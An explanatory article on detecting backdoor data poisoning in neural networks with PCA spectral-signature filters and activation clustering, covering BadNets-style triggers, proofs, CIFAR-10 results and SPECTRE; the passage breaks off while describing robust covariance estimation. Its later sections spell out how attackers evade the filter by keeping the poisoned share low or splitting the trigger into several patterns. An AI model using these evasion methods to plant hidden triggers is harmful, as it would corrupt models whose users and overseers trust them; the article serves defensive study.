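# PCA-based activation filtering against backdoor poisoning: how it works, why it often fails, and what it costs in clean accuracy

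## What is a backdoor attack, and what does a PCA filter examine?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on almost every input but give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a few coloured pixels in a photograph, an odd phrase in a text, or dead code (code that never runs) in a program. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by slipping a small number of altered examples into the training data, a method called backdoor poisoning. The model then learns the link between trigger and output along with everything else in the data.

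Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique that Karl Pearson devised in 1901, finds the direction in which a set of measurements varies most. Since 2018 researchers have used it to try to find the altered examples. A PCA filter trains a model on the suspect data, runs PCA on the numbers that the model computes internally for each training example, deletes the examples that lie furthest out along the resulting direction, and retrains. The defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like. But the filter may not stop the attack, and the deletions may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

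### The first attacks

*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), credits the first backdoor attack on deep neural networks to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They added copies of training digits to the training data, each with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label, and retrained the network. For all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the retrained network gave the false label to at least 99.9% of the digits with the pixel, while its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

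Gu and colleagues then backdoored a detector for American road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker in that work trains the model on the customer's behalf. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the existing training data and can only add examples. Against face-recognition systems, about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 still gave an attack success rate above 90%. The trigger could be a physical object, such as a pair of reading glasses.

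### A grey pixel in CIFAR-10

Much of the research on PCA filters uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled. It has ten classes, including airplane, bird, cat and truck, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which introduced PCA filtering against backdoors, describes an attack on this dataset. The attacker takes a few hundred airplane images, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them "bird", and adds them to the training set. A viewer might mistake the pixel for cloud. The grey pixel is the trigger, and bird is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

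Two numbers describe how the model behaves afterwards. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, define clean accuracy as the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model puts in the target class. In the airplane example the ASR comes from stamping the pixel on the 1,000 test airplanes and counting how many the model calls birds. These are the results for one airplane-to-bird attack from Tran and colleagues:

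| Poisoned images added | Relative to the 5,000 clean birds | Relative to the 50,000 clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 92.67% | 1.2% |
| 250 | 5% | 0.5% | 92.27% | 74.2% |
| 500 | 10% | 1% | 92.32% | 89.8% |

The third number is the poisoning rate, usually written ε. The table gives it twice because papers define it in two ways. Li et al. divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set, while Tran et al. divide it by the size of one class. The same 250 poisoned airplane images are a rate of 0.5% under the first definition and 5% under the second, so a reader who compares papers without checking the denominator can be off by a factor of ten.

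Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as properly installed at an ASR of roughly 90%. For this trigger, 250 images were not quite enough to reach that level, but 500 were. Other triggers were easier to learn, and in one attack aimed at the horse class, 250 images gave an ASR of 99.8%. In the first row, a network that has never seen a poisoned image still classifies 1.2% of the triggered airplanes as birds because it makes ordinary mistakes. In one of the attacks on the cat class, this baseline was 8%. A perfect defence would reduce the ASR to the baseline, which may be above zero.

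In the clean-accuracy column, all three models are within half a percentage point of each other, which makes these attacks hard to notice. People usually check a model by scoring it on held-out test data, but none of the 10,000 test images here contains the trigger, so the score doesn't measure how the model behaves when the trigger appears. Gao and colleagues conclude that testing on held-out data cannot expose a backdoor, however large the test set. The same check works quite well against older forms of data poisoning, which aim to make a model worse overall.

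### What the attacker and the defender control

The attacker in the airplane example can change only the training data. Li and colleagues sort backdoor scenarios by how much of the process the attacker controls, and this is the most restricted one they list. The victim uses a dataset from a third party, which the attacker can alter, but the defender runs the training and can clean the data first. Tran and his co-authors assume the attacker also knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but has no further control.

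The scenario is fairly realistic for data from the web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites work by Carlini and others on LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset by buying expired domains that it still pointed to.

In the setting Han and colleagues study, the defender does not know how many examples are poisoned, which ones they are, what the target class is or which attack produced them. Many defences make up for this with a verified set, a batch of examples that someone has inspected and found clean. Some need 100 images, others need 1,000, and one uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10. PCA filters in their original form use only the suspect data.

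Inspecting a sample of images would probably expose the attack in the running example, since anyone who looked through a hundred "birds" would find several airplanes. More careful attackers use clean-label poisoning, in which they alter images that already belong to the target class, so the labels remain correct. In an experiment by Han et al., 48 professional annotators examined images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons. A mostly clean verified set does not solve the problem either. One detector that relies on 100 verified images did worse than random guessing when just one of them was poisoned.

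### Hidden activations and PCA

The trigger is only one of the picture's 1,024 pixels, so the pixels contain very little evidence for a statistical filter to detect. PCA filters therefore examine the activations the network computes from the picture.

A neural network turns an input into an answer in stages, or layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function:

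$$a^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $a^{(\ell-1)}$ is the previous layer's list, $W^{(\ell)}$ and $b^{(\ell)}$ are the weights and offsets the network learns in training, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. For an intermediate layer, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the input's vector of hidden activations, with one entry per neuron. A layer with 64 neurons turns every photograph into a point in 64-dimensional space. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to larger features that matter for the final answer.

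A backdoor can be far more conspicuous in a network's activations than in the image. In the last convolutional layer of their road-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was on the sign. The sticker made no difference to the other neurons. This result shows why activations are a sensible place to look, but it comes from one network whose attacker also ran the training, so it does not show that every backdoor leaves such a clear pattern.

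PCA is a way to find such a mark without knowing which neurons to watch. Take all $n$ training images with the label "bird", and write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for their activation vectors at one chosen layer. The first step is to centre the vectors: compute the average $\bar a$ and subtract it from each, so that what remains is how each image differs from the typical "bird". The second is to find the direction in which the centred vectors are most spread out. Formally this is the unit vector $v$ that maximises the variance

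$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and it is known as the top principal component. The last step measures each image along that direction, by computing $(a_i - \bar a)\cdot v$. One number now stands for a vector of 64, and images with a number far from zero are the unusual ones.

Suppose a filter examines two neurons on ten images labelled "bird", of which eight are real birds and two are airplanes with the grey pixel. Neuron A responds to wings and outputs 4 or 6, equally often among the birds and among the airplanes. Neuron B responds to the pixel and outputs 0 for every bird and 10 for both airplanes. The averages are 5 and 2. After centring, neuron A's values are −1 and +1, with a variance of 1. Neuron B's values are −2 for the birds and +8 for the airplanes, with a variance of 16. Because the two neurons are uncorrelated, the top principal component lies along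 neuron B, which has the larger variance. Any cutoff between −2 and +8 on that component separates both poisoned images from all the real birds.

The top component pointed along neuron B only because that neuron's readings varied most. The calculation did not use the fact that two of the images were poisoned. If the wings of ordinary birds had varied more, the top component would have pointed along neuron A.

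Defenders can use the result to delete training examples that lie far out along the top component, then retrain the model. This is the PCA filter proper. Alternatively, they can leave the data unchanged and subtract suspicious directions from the activations while the model runs. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) uses singular value decomposition, the standard method for computing PCA, to look for such directions in a network's final layer.

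### Why a defence needs two scores

A method can get an excellent ASR or an excellent clean accuracy without being a real defence. If a defender deletes every training image labelled "bird", the retrained model has no examples from which to learn that answer, so the ASR drops to essentially zero. But the model also misclassifies the 1,000 real birds in the test set, so its clean accuracy cannot exceed 90%. A defender who does nothing keeps a clean accuracy of 92.3%, but the ASR is 89.8%.

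Han and colleagues want a defence to make the attack fail, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and discard few examples, and they point out that these goals conflict. A filter that removes more examples catches more poison but also discards more clean images. When they tested their own method against backdoor attacks, only one rival reached a significantly lower attack success rate (ASR), and it did so by discarding so much training data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

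Even together, ASR and clean accuracy can make a defence look better than it is, because clean accuracy is an average over classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) shows that if one of $C$ equally large classes loses $\delta$ points of accuracy and the others don't change, overall accuracy falls by only $\delta/C$. A 20-point loss on CIFAR-10's bird class would lower overall accuracy by 2 points. Gains in other classes can hide the loss completely. In one of the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, a repair method called D3 cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, yet the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. D3 adjusts the weights of a trained model rather than filtering data, but averaging can hide a filter's damage in the same way, and a filter may well do most of its damage in the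 class from which it deletes the most examples.

The ASR also has weaknesses. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone because the ASR was low later returned or could be reactivated. Computing the ASR also requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted it, but a company with a suspect dataset does not. After running a filter, the company can measure how much clean accuracy it has lost but cannot directly measure whether the backdoor is still there.

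## How does PCA pick out poisoned examples?

The PCA filter that Tran and colleagues proposed needs a suspect training set and a guess at how many poisoned examples it contains. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Choose one hidden layer. Take the $n$ training images that share a label, run them through the network, and record their activation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at that layer.
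3. Subtract the average $\bar a$ from each vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$, with one column per neuron.
4. Compute $v$, the top right singular vector of $M$.
5. Give each image the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Delete the $1.5\varepsilon$ images with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.
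7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on the images that remain.

The first step plants the backdoor because only a network that has learned the trigger has activations that respond strongly to it. When Tran and colleagues ran the method directly on the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

The vector $v$ in step 4 is the top principal component. The squared length of $Mv$ is the sum of the squared projections of all the images onto $v$, which is $n$ times the variance along $v$, so the same direction maximises both. Step 5 squares the projection because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the poisoned images can have either large positive or large negative projections.

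In the earlier example with two neurons and ten "birds", the eight real birds score $(-2)^2 = 4$ and the two airplanes score $8^2 = 64$. A defender who guesses that two images are poisoned deletes three images, the two airplanes and one real bird.

### Choices the defender has to make

Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last block of their network because the filter removed more poisoned images there, on average, than anywhere else. A real defender cannot choose a layer this way, because they don't know which images are poisoned. But Tran and colleagues also found that many of the later layers worked, so the exact choice may not matter much.

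The removal budget is harder to get right. The filter removes 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned images, in case a few clean images score higher than some of the poisoned ones. But it applies this budget to every class, because the defender doesn't know which one is the target. On CIFAR-10, a defender who guesses 500 poisoned images deletes 750 from each of ten classes, or 7,500 images, to catch at most 500. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of these deletions by first estimating which class is the target and filtering only that one.

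Software defaults can make the deletions much larger. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's open-source module *art.defences.detector.poison* implements the filter, and its documentation gives a default expected poison share of 33% and a default multiplier of 1.5. Multiplied together, these set the deletion at about half of every class.

### Why poison can turn the top component

Suppose the activation vectors for one label come from two groups. The clean images have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, and the poisoned images have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$. A group with covariance $\Sigma$ has variance $u^\top \Sigma u$ along any unit vector $u$. The gap between the two means is $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$.

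In the formulas below, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of all images with the label, rather than a number of images as in the algorithm. Tran and colleagues report adding 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones as 10% poisoning, but here $\varepsilon$ is $500/5{,}500$, or 9.1%.

The covariance of the combined images is

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

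The first term is the ordinary variation among clean images, such as different wings, poses and backgrounds, weighted by their share of the class. The second is the variation among the poisoned images, which contributes little when $\varepsilon$ is small. The third comes entirely from the distance between the two groups. It adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, called the spectral signature, only along the line that joins the two means.

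The third term arises because the combined mean lies between the two group means, at a distance $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the clean one and $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

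In the two-neuron example, the poisoned share is 0.2 and the groups are 10 apart on neuron B, so the formula gives $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 16$, which equals the variance of neuron B.

The term grows with the square of the distance between the groups, but only roughly linearly with the share of examples that are poisoned. If an attacker poisons a tenth as many examples, the groups have to be about three times as far apart for the term to stay the same size.

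### A sufficient condition

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works when the groups are far enough apart. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Their condition is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When this condition holds, there is a cutoff for distance from the overall mean along $v$ such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images lie above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images lie below it.

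The proof has two parts, and the first shows that $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$. The variance in the direction of $\Delta$ is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, because the third term alone contributes that much. Since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along $v$ is at least as large. But the ordinary variation in the two groups can supply at most $\sigma^2$ of it, and the rest has to come from the gap between the means:

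$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(v\cdot\Delta)^2$$

Substituting the condition into this inequality gives $(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. The top component $v$ therefore preserves at least two thirds of the squared distance between the group means, so the means are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$.

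The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever the shape of the data, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of a group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the group's mean along a given direction, so two groups whose means are twice that distance apart overlap very little. The outlier score measures distance from the overall mean in either direction along the line. When poison is rare, the overall mean is close to the clean mean, so clean images score low and poisoned images score high. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to tighten them.

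They also prove a version for finite training sets, which replaces the 6 with a 10, requires enough images for the number of neurons, and holds with a probability of at least 90%. The required distances grow quickly as the poison gets rarer:

| Poisoned share of the class (ε) | Distance required by the basic condition | Distance required by the finite-sample version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ |
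| 5% | 11σ | 14σ |
| 1% | 24σ | 32σ |

The factor of 1.5 in the algorithm is a practical choice that the proof doesn't justify. The proof allows nearly as many clean images as poisoned ones to lie above the cutoff, so in the worst case a defender would have to delete almost $2\varepsilon$ to be sure of catching the poison.

### The filter can work when the condition fails

The condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for the filter to separate the groups.

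One reason is that Chebyshev's inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$, it allows 10% of a group to lie more than 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, whereas the true share for a bell curve is about 0.16%. Another is that the condition treats the data as if it varied as much in every direction as in the widest one. For two round, bell-shaped clouds of equal width, with 1% of the points in the poisoned one, the top component points straight from one cloud to the other if there is plenty of data. A gap of 6σ is then enough to put fewer than 1% of each group on the wrong side of a cutoff, but the condition requires 24σ.

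The airplane attack from the first section seems to be a real case of the same thing. Tran and colleagues measured the three largest singular values of the centred activations with and without poison, for that attack and for one in which cars with a brown pixel carry the label "cat":

| Images in the class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned airplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
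| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the poison seems to have added a new top direction and pushed the others down one place. The second value with poison is close to the first without it, and the third with poison is close to the second without it.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the distance between the groups' means. The airplanes moved the average activation of the class by 6.19. If there were 500 of them, as in the paper's plots, that shift is one eleventh of the distance, so the distance is about 68. The top singular value for clean birds corresponds to a variance of $1{,}194^2/5{,}000 \approx 285$, or a standard deviation (σ) of about 17. By this estimate, the groups were only about 4σ apart, half of what the condition requires, yet the filter caught 493 of the 500 airplanes.

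The covariance formula shows why that was enough. With a gap of 68, the third term is about 384, which is more than the largest variance among the clean birds. With 250 airplanes and the same gap, the term would have been about 210, comparable to the ordinary variation among birds. The filter did perform worse in the experiment with 250 airplanes.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 attacks on a ResNet, a standard type of image network, running each once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500. The triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes in various colours and positions. The table gives eight of the 36 runs, including the one in which the filter missed the most poison. The last column gives the baseline ASR, measured on a network trained on clean data.

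| Target class | Poisoned images added | ASR before filtering | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (airplanes, grey pixel) | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird (airplanes, grey pixel) | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
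| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat (another trigger) | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. The attack success rate after retraining was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the baseline, and clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The filter missed more poison when the network had learned the backdoor less well. In every run where the ASR was above 95% before filtering, at most 4 poisoned images survived. This fits the idea behind the method that when a network relies heavily on the trigger, its activations respond strongly to it, which makes the poison easier to find.

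In the first row, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned airplanes, a recall of 77%, yet the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A filter doesn't have to find all the poison if what remains is too little for the network to learn the trigger. Hayase and colleagues found that a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 stops working at around 64 poisoned images, just above the 57 left here. That threshold depends on the trigger, so it isn't a general safety margin. A trigger that a network learns from 20 images would still have worked after the same filtering.

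Two other groups obtained similar results against simple attacks. Hayase and colleagues ran the filter against a single-pixel attack at 10% of the target class, and it removed 94% of the poison. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, put a white square on 5% of the whole training set, about 2,500 images, and the filter cut the ASR to 1.5%. They used a VGG network, an older design than ResNet. Even in the worst of Tran and colleagues' own VGG runs, only 23 of 500 poisoned images survived and the ASR fell from 83.5% to 2.0%.

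All of these attackers used a small visible mark and a false label, and none of them tried to evade the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested a subtler attack, and the filter missed every poisoned image for most pairs of classes.

### A class that contains both cats and dogs

The filter depends on the poison standing out from the ordinary variation in a class, so poison should be harder to detect in a more varied class. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's cat and dog classes into one class called "pets". In separate attacks, they then labelled poisoned automobiles as pets and poisoned pets as automobiles.

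In all eight runs with automobiles labelled as pets, the filter removed every poisoned image. With pets labelled as automobiles, between 0 and 6 poisoned images remained. Filtering reduced the attack success rate from about 90% or higher to at most 0.3%.

The result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. Cats and dogs look alike at 32 by 32 pixels, and a network can label both as "pets" without keeping their activations far apart.

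### Activation clustering

A second defence from the same year, proposed by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looks for a separate group of points instead of a few points far out along one direction. They observed that a backdoored network gives a real bird and a triggered airplane the same label but uses different features to do so: bird-like features for the bird, and airplane-like features plus the trigger for the airplane. They expected this difference to show in the activations.

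Their method also trains a network on the suspect data, then examines the last hidden layer's activations one class at a time. It reduces each activation vector to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high-dimensional spaces. Finally, it runs k-means, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

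Unlike the PCA filter, this procedure needs no removal budget, because the number of points it deletes depends on the size of the suspicious cluster. But it still depends on the distance between the groups. K-means searches for the split with the smallest total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Separating the poisoned points from the clean ones lowers that total by $n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which is $n$ times the third term of the covariance formula. If cutting the clean points in half along their widest direction would lower the total more, k-means splits the clean points instead.

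### PCA or independent component analysis?

Activation clustering originally used independent component analysis (ICA) to reduce activations to ten numbers, though descriptions of the method disagree about this step. ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another, rather than the directions of greatest variance that PCA finds. Chen and colleagues tried both PCA and ICA and found ICA more effective. They used PCA only to draw their three-dimensional plots.

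Some later papers repeat this correctly, including Tan and Shokri's and *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021). BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, reduces the activations by PCA in its *defense.ac* implementation, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers PCA, ICA and a third method. Two papers that report results for "activation clustering" may therefore have run different algorithms.

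Chen and colleagues don't explain why ICA did better. One plausible reason is that ICA usually rescales its components to equal variance. Without that rescaling, as in plain PCA, the directions in which clean images vary most dominate the distances that k-means uses.

### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to do this.

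The recommended method, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. The new network should label most real birds as birds, but it should label poisoned airplanes as airplanes because it never learned the trigger. The defender divides the number of images classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In the experiments, poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.13 and clean ones had ratios of at least 3.5. The drawback is that the defender has to train another network.

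Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes much less computation. When 15% of a class was poisoned, k-means usually split it 85 to 15, while clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. This method requires the defender to assume a maximum poisoning rate. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also has a cruder option that labels the smaller cluster as poison. Given those splits, deleting that cluster would remove between 30% and 50% of a clean class's images.

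The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, but two of the poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold would have separated every poisoned class from the clean ones.

### How well clustering worked

Activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. Activation clustering made no mistakes on a set of American road signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

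Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They suggest that a backdoored network must still distinguish the source class from the target class to be accurate on ordinary inputs, so the poisoned images stay close to their source class and away from the target. The network does not need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once they share a label. This explanation would also fit the PCA filter's success with cats and dogs.

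After finding the poisoned digits, they repaired the network by correcting the labels and continuing training on those images alone. This took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch on the full dataset.

These results come from easier conditions than those in Tran and colleagues' experiments. At least 10% of the target class was poisoned in every test, and the digits and road signs are simpler images than the photographs in CIFAR-10. Clustering did work well on CIFAR-10 for Tan and Shokri, cutting the ASR to 1.9%, but they used about 2,500 poisoned images and a 16-pixel trigger. Clustering is less promising against subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey, gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean activations do not separate well enough for clustering.

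## Why can the top principal component miss poison that is separable?

Even when clean and poisoned images are far apart, the top component can miss the poison because ordinary variation among the clean images pulls it away from the direction that separates the two groups.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the network has only two neurons at the chosen layer, and their activations are uncorrelated. Among the clean images with one label, the first activation has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The poisoned images vary in the same way, but their second activation is 10 higher on average. The groups are therefore ten standard deviations apart in the second activation. If both are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one image in a million.

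The poison doesn't change the variance on the first axis. On the second, the covariance formula from the previous section gives a variance of $1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\times 100$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of all images with the label.

| Poisoned share of the class | Variance on first axis | Variance on second axis | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 5.75 | First axis (misses the poison) |
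| 10% | 9 | 10 | Second axis (finds the poison) |
| 5%, after whitening | 1 | 5.75 | Second axis (finds the poison) |

When 5% of a class is poisoned, the filter ranks images along an axis on which poisoned and clean images look the same. In a class of 1,000 images with 50 poisoned, it would delete 75 images and catch about four of the poisoned ones, no better than deleting at random. The top component switches to the axis that separates the two groups when the poisoned share reaches about 8.8%. Just above that share, the filter removes nearly all the poison, but an attacker can evade it by staying just below, even though the gap between the groups is the same in both cases.

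The last row of the table shows the effect of whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Here that means dividing the first activation by 3. The general formula is

$$\tilde a_i = \Sigma_D^{-1/2}(a_i - \mu_D)$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\Sigma_D$ are the mean and covariance of the clean images. After whitening, any direction with a variance well above 1 is suspicious.

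But the defender doesn't know $\mu_D$ or $\Sigma_D$, and whitening with the covariance of the whole suspect class doesn't solve the problem. It would divide the second activation by $\sqrt{5.75}$, so both axes would have variance 1 and the choice of top principal component would be arbitrary.

### Masking in real activations

Hayase and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one attack, they labelled 250 altered images of trucks as "deer". Along the top two principal components, the poisoned images were indistinguishable from real deer. The two groups separated along another pair of directions, but the activations varied less there, so PCA ranked those directions lower. They concluded that poisoned data commonly differs from clean data in low-variance directions, which is why the PCA filter failed against most of the attacks they tried.

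Some of their results show the sudden switch expected from the example. In one clean-label attack, they perturbed images of deer to make them harder to recognise and added a small patch to each corner, so that the network would rely on the patch. The PCA filter removed all of the poisoned images when there were 250, but only 1 when there were 125. With a slightly different kind of perturbation, it removed all of the 250 but none of the 125.

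The change was more gradual for trucks with a single coloured pixel. The filter caught 471 of 500, 103 of 250 and 0 of 125. It had caught 193 of 250 airplanes labelled as birds in the experiments by Tran and colleagues. Masking could explain the difference, because the result near the switching point depends on how much the clean images of the target class vary.

Against a faint sine wave added to the whole image, the filter did worse than chance. It removed 19 of 500 poisoned images in one case and 2 of 250 in another, while deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 68 and 18. The poisoned trucks must have been closer to the centre along the top component than a typical deer. That is plausible, since trucks probably don't vary much in the features that distinguish one deer from another.

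### Splitting the trigger into several patterns

An attacker can also hide the poison by spreading it over several directions. Hayase and colleagues borrowed the idea from an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. The attacker divides the poisoned images into $m$ groups and adds a different pixel to the images in each group. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts all $m$ pixels on the same image.

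Adding a third activation to the example, also with a clean variance of 1, shows why this works. The attacker poisons 10% of the class, but shifts half of the poisoned images by 10 on the second axis and the other half by 10 on the third. The largest variance in the plane of those two axes is now 6 instead of 10. The first axis, with variance 9, is the top component again, so the filter misses poison that it would have caught if every poisoned image had used the same pattern. In general, if the poison is split into $m$ equal groups that shift the activations in perpendicular directions, each group adds about $1/m$ of the variance that a single group would add.

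Of 500 poisoned trucks, the PCA filter removed 471 when they all had the same pixel, 172 when the attacker used two different pixels, and 147 when the attacker used three. After retraining, the attack success rate was still 91.4% with two pixels and 97.0% with three.

Showing all the pixels together makes up for the network learning each one from fewer examples. In the undefended three-pixel attack with 500 images, a single pixel worked 74.2% of the time and all three together 99.0%. But the attacker can spread the poison only so thinly. With 125 images, the two-pixel attack had an ASR of only 10.6%, compared with 62.7% for a single pixel.

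Splitting the poison between two triggers doesn't always help the attacker hide it. Of 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 19 when all of them had the same sine wave and 176 when the attacker used two different waves. The single wave was already well hidden, and splitting the poison seems to have moved some of it into a direction that PCA examined.

### Examining more directions

The filter could score images on several principal components instead of one. This would work in the two-dimensional example, where the poisoned images lie so far out on the second axis that their total distance from the mean distinguishes them from clean images.

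*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tests the approach on models of program code, found that detection needs many components when the poisoning rate is low and few when it is high. Masking would produce this pattern, because rarer poison adds less variance and so appears in lower-ranked components. A defender who doesn't know the rate therefore can't tell how many components to use.

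Using all the principal components isn't enough, because without whitening, the directions in which clean images vary most dominate the total. Tran and colleagues ranked images by the overall length of their activation vectors and found substantial overlap between the clean and poisoned groups.

### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE stands for Spectral Poison ExCision Through Robust Estimation. It tries to estimate how clean images vary from data that contains poison, then whitens the data with that estimate. After training a network on the suspect data and guessing the target class, the defender takes these steps:

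1. Centre the activation vectors of that class and project them onto their top $k$ principal components.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images from the projected vectors.
3. Whiten all the vectors, clean and poisoned, with those estimates.
4. Give each image an outlier score and delete the highest-scoring ones, up to 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.
5. Retrain the network on the remaining data.

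For the second step, Hayase and colleagues use an algorithm by Diakonikolas and others that can estimate the mean and covariance of Gaussian data even when a small share of the points is corrupt. It first subtracts the vectors in pairs to cancel out the unknown mean. It then computes their covariance and searches for a quadratic combination of the coordinates that varies more than it would in Gaussian data with that covariance. If it finds one, it drops the most extreme vectors and repeats the process. Once it finds none, it returns the covariance of the remaining vectors. It then estimates the mean with a similar search, one direction at a time.

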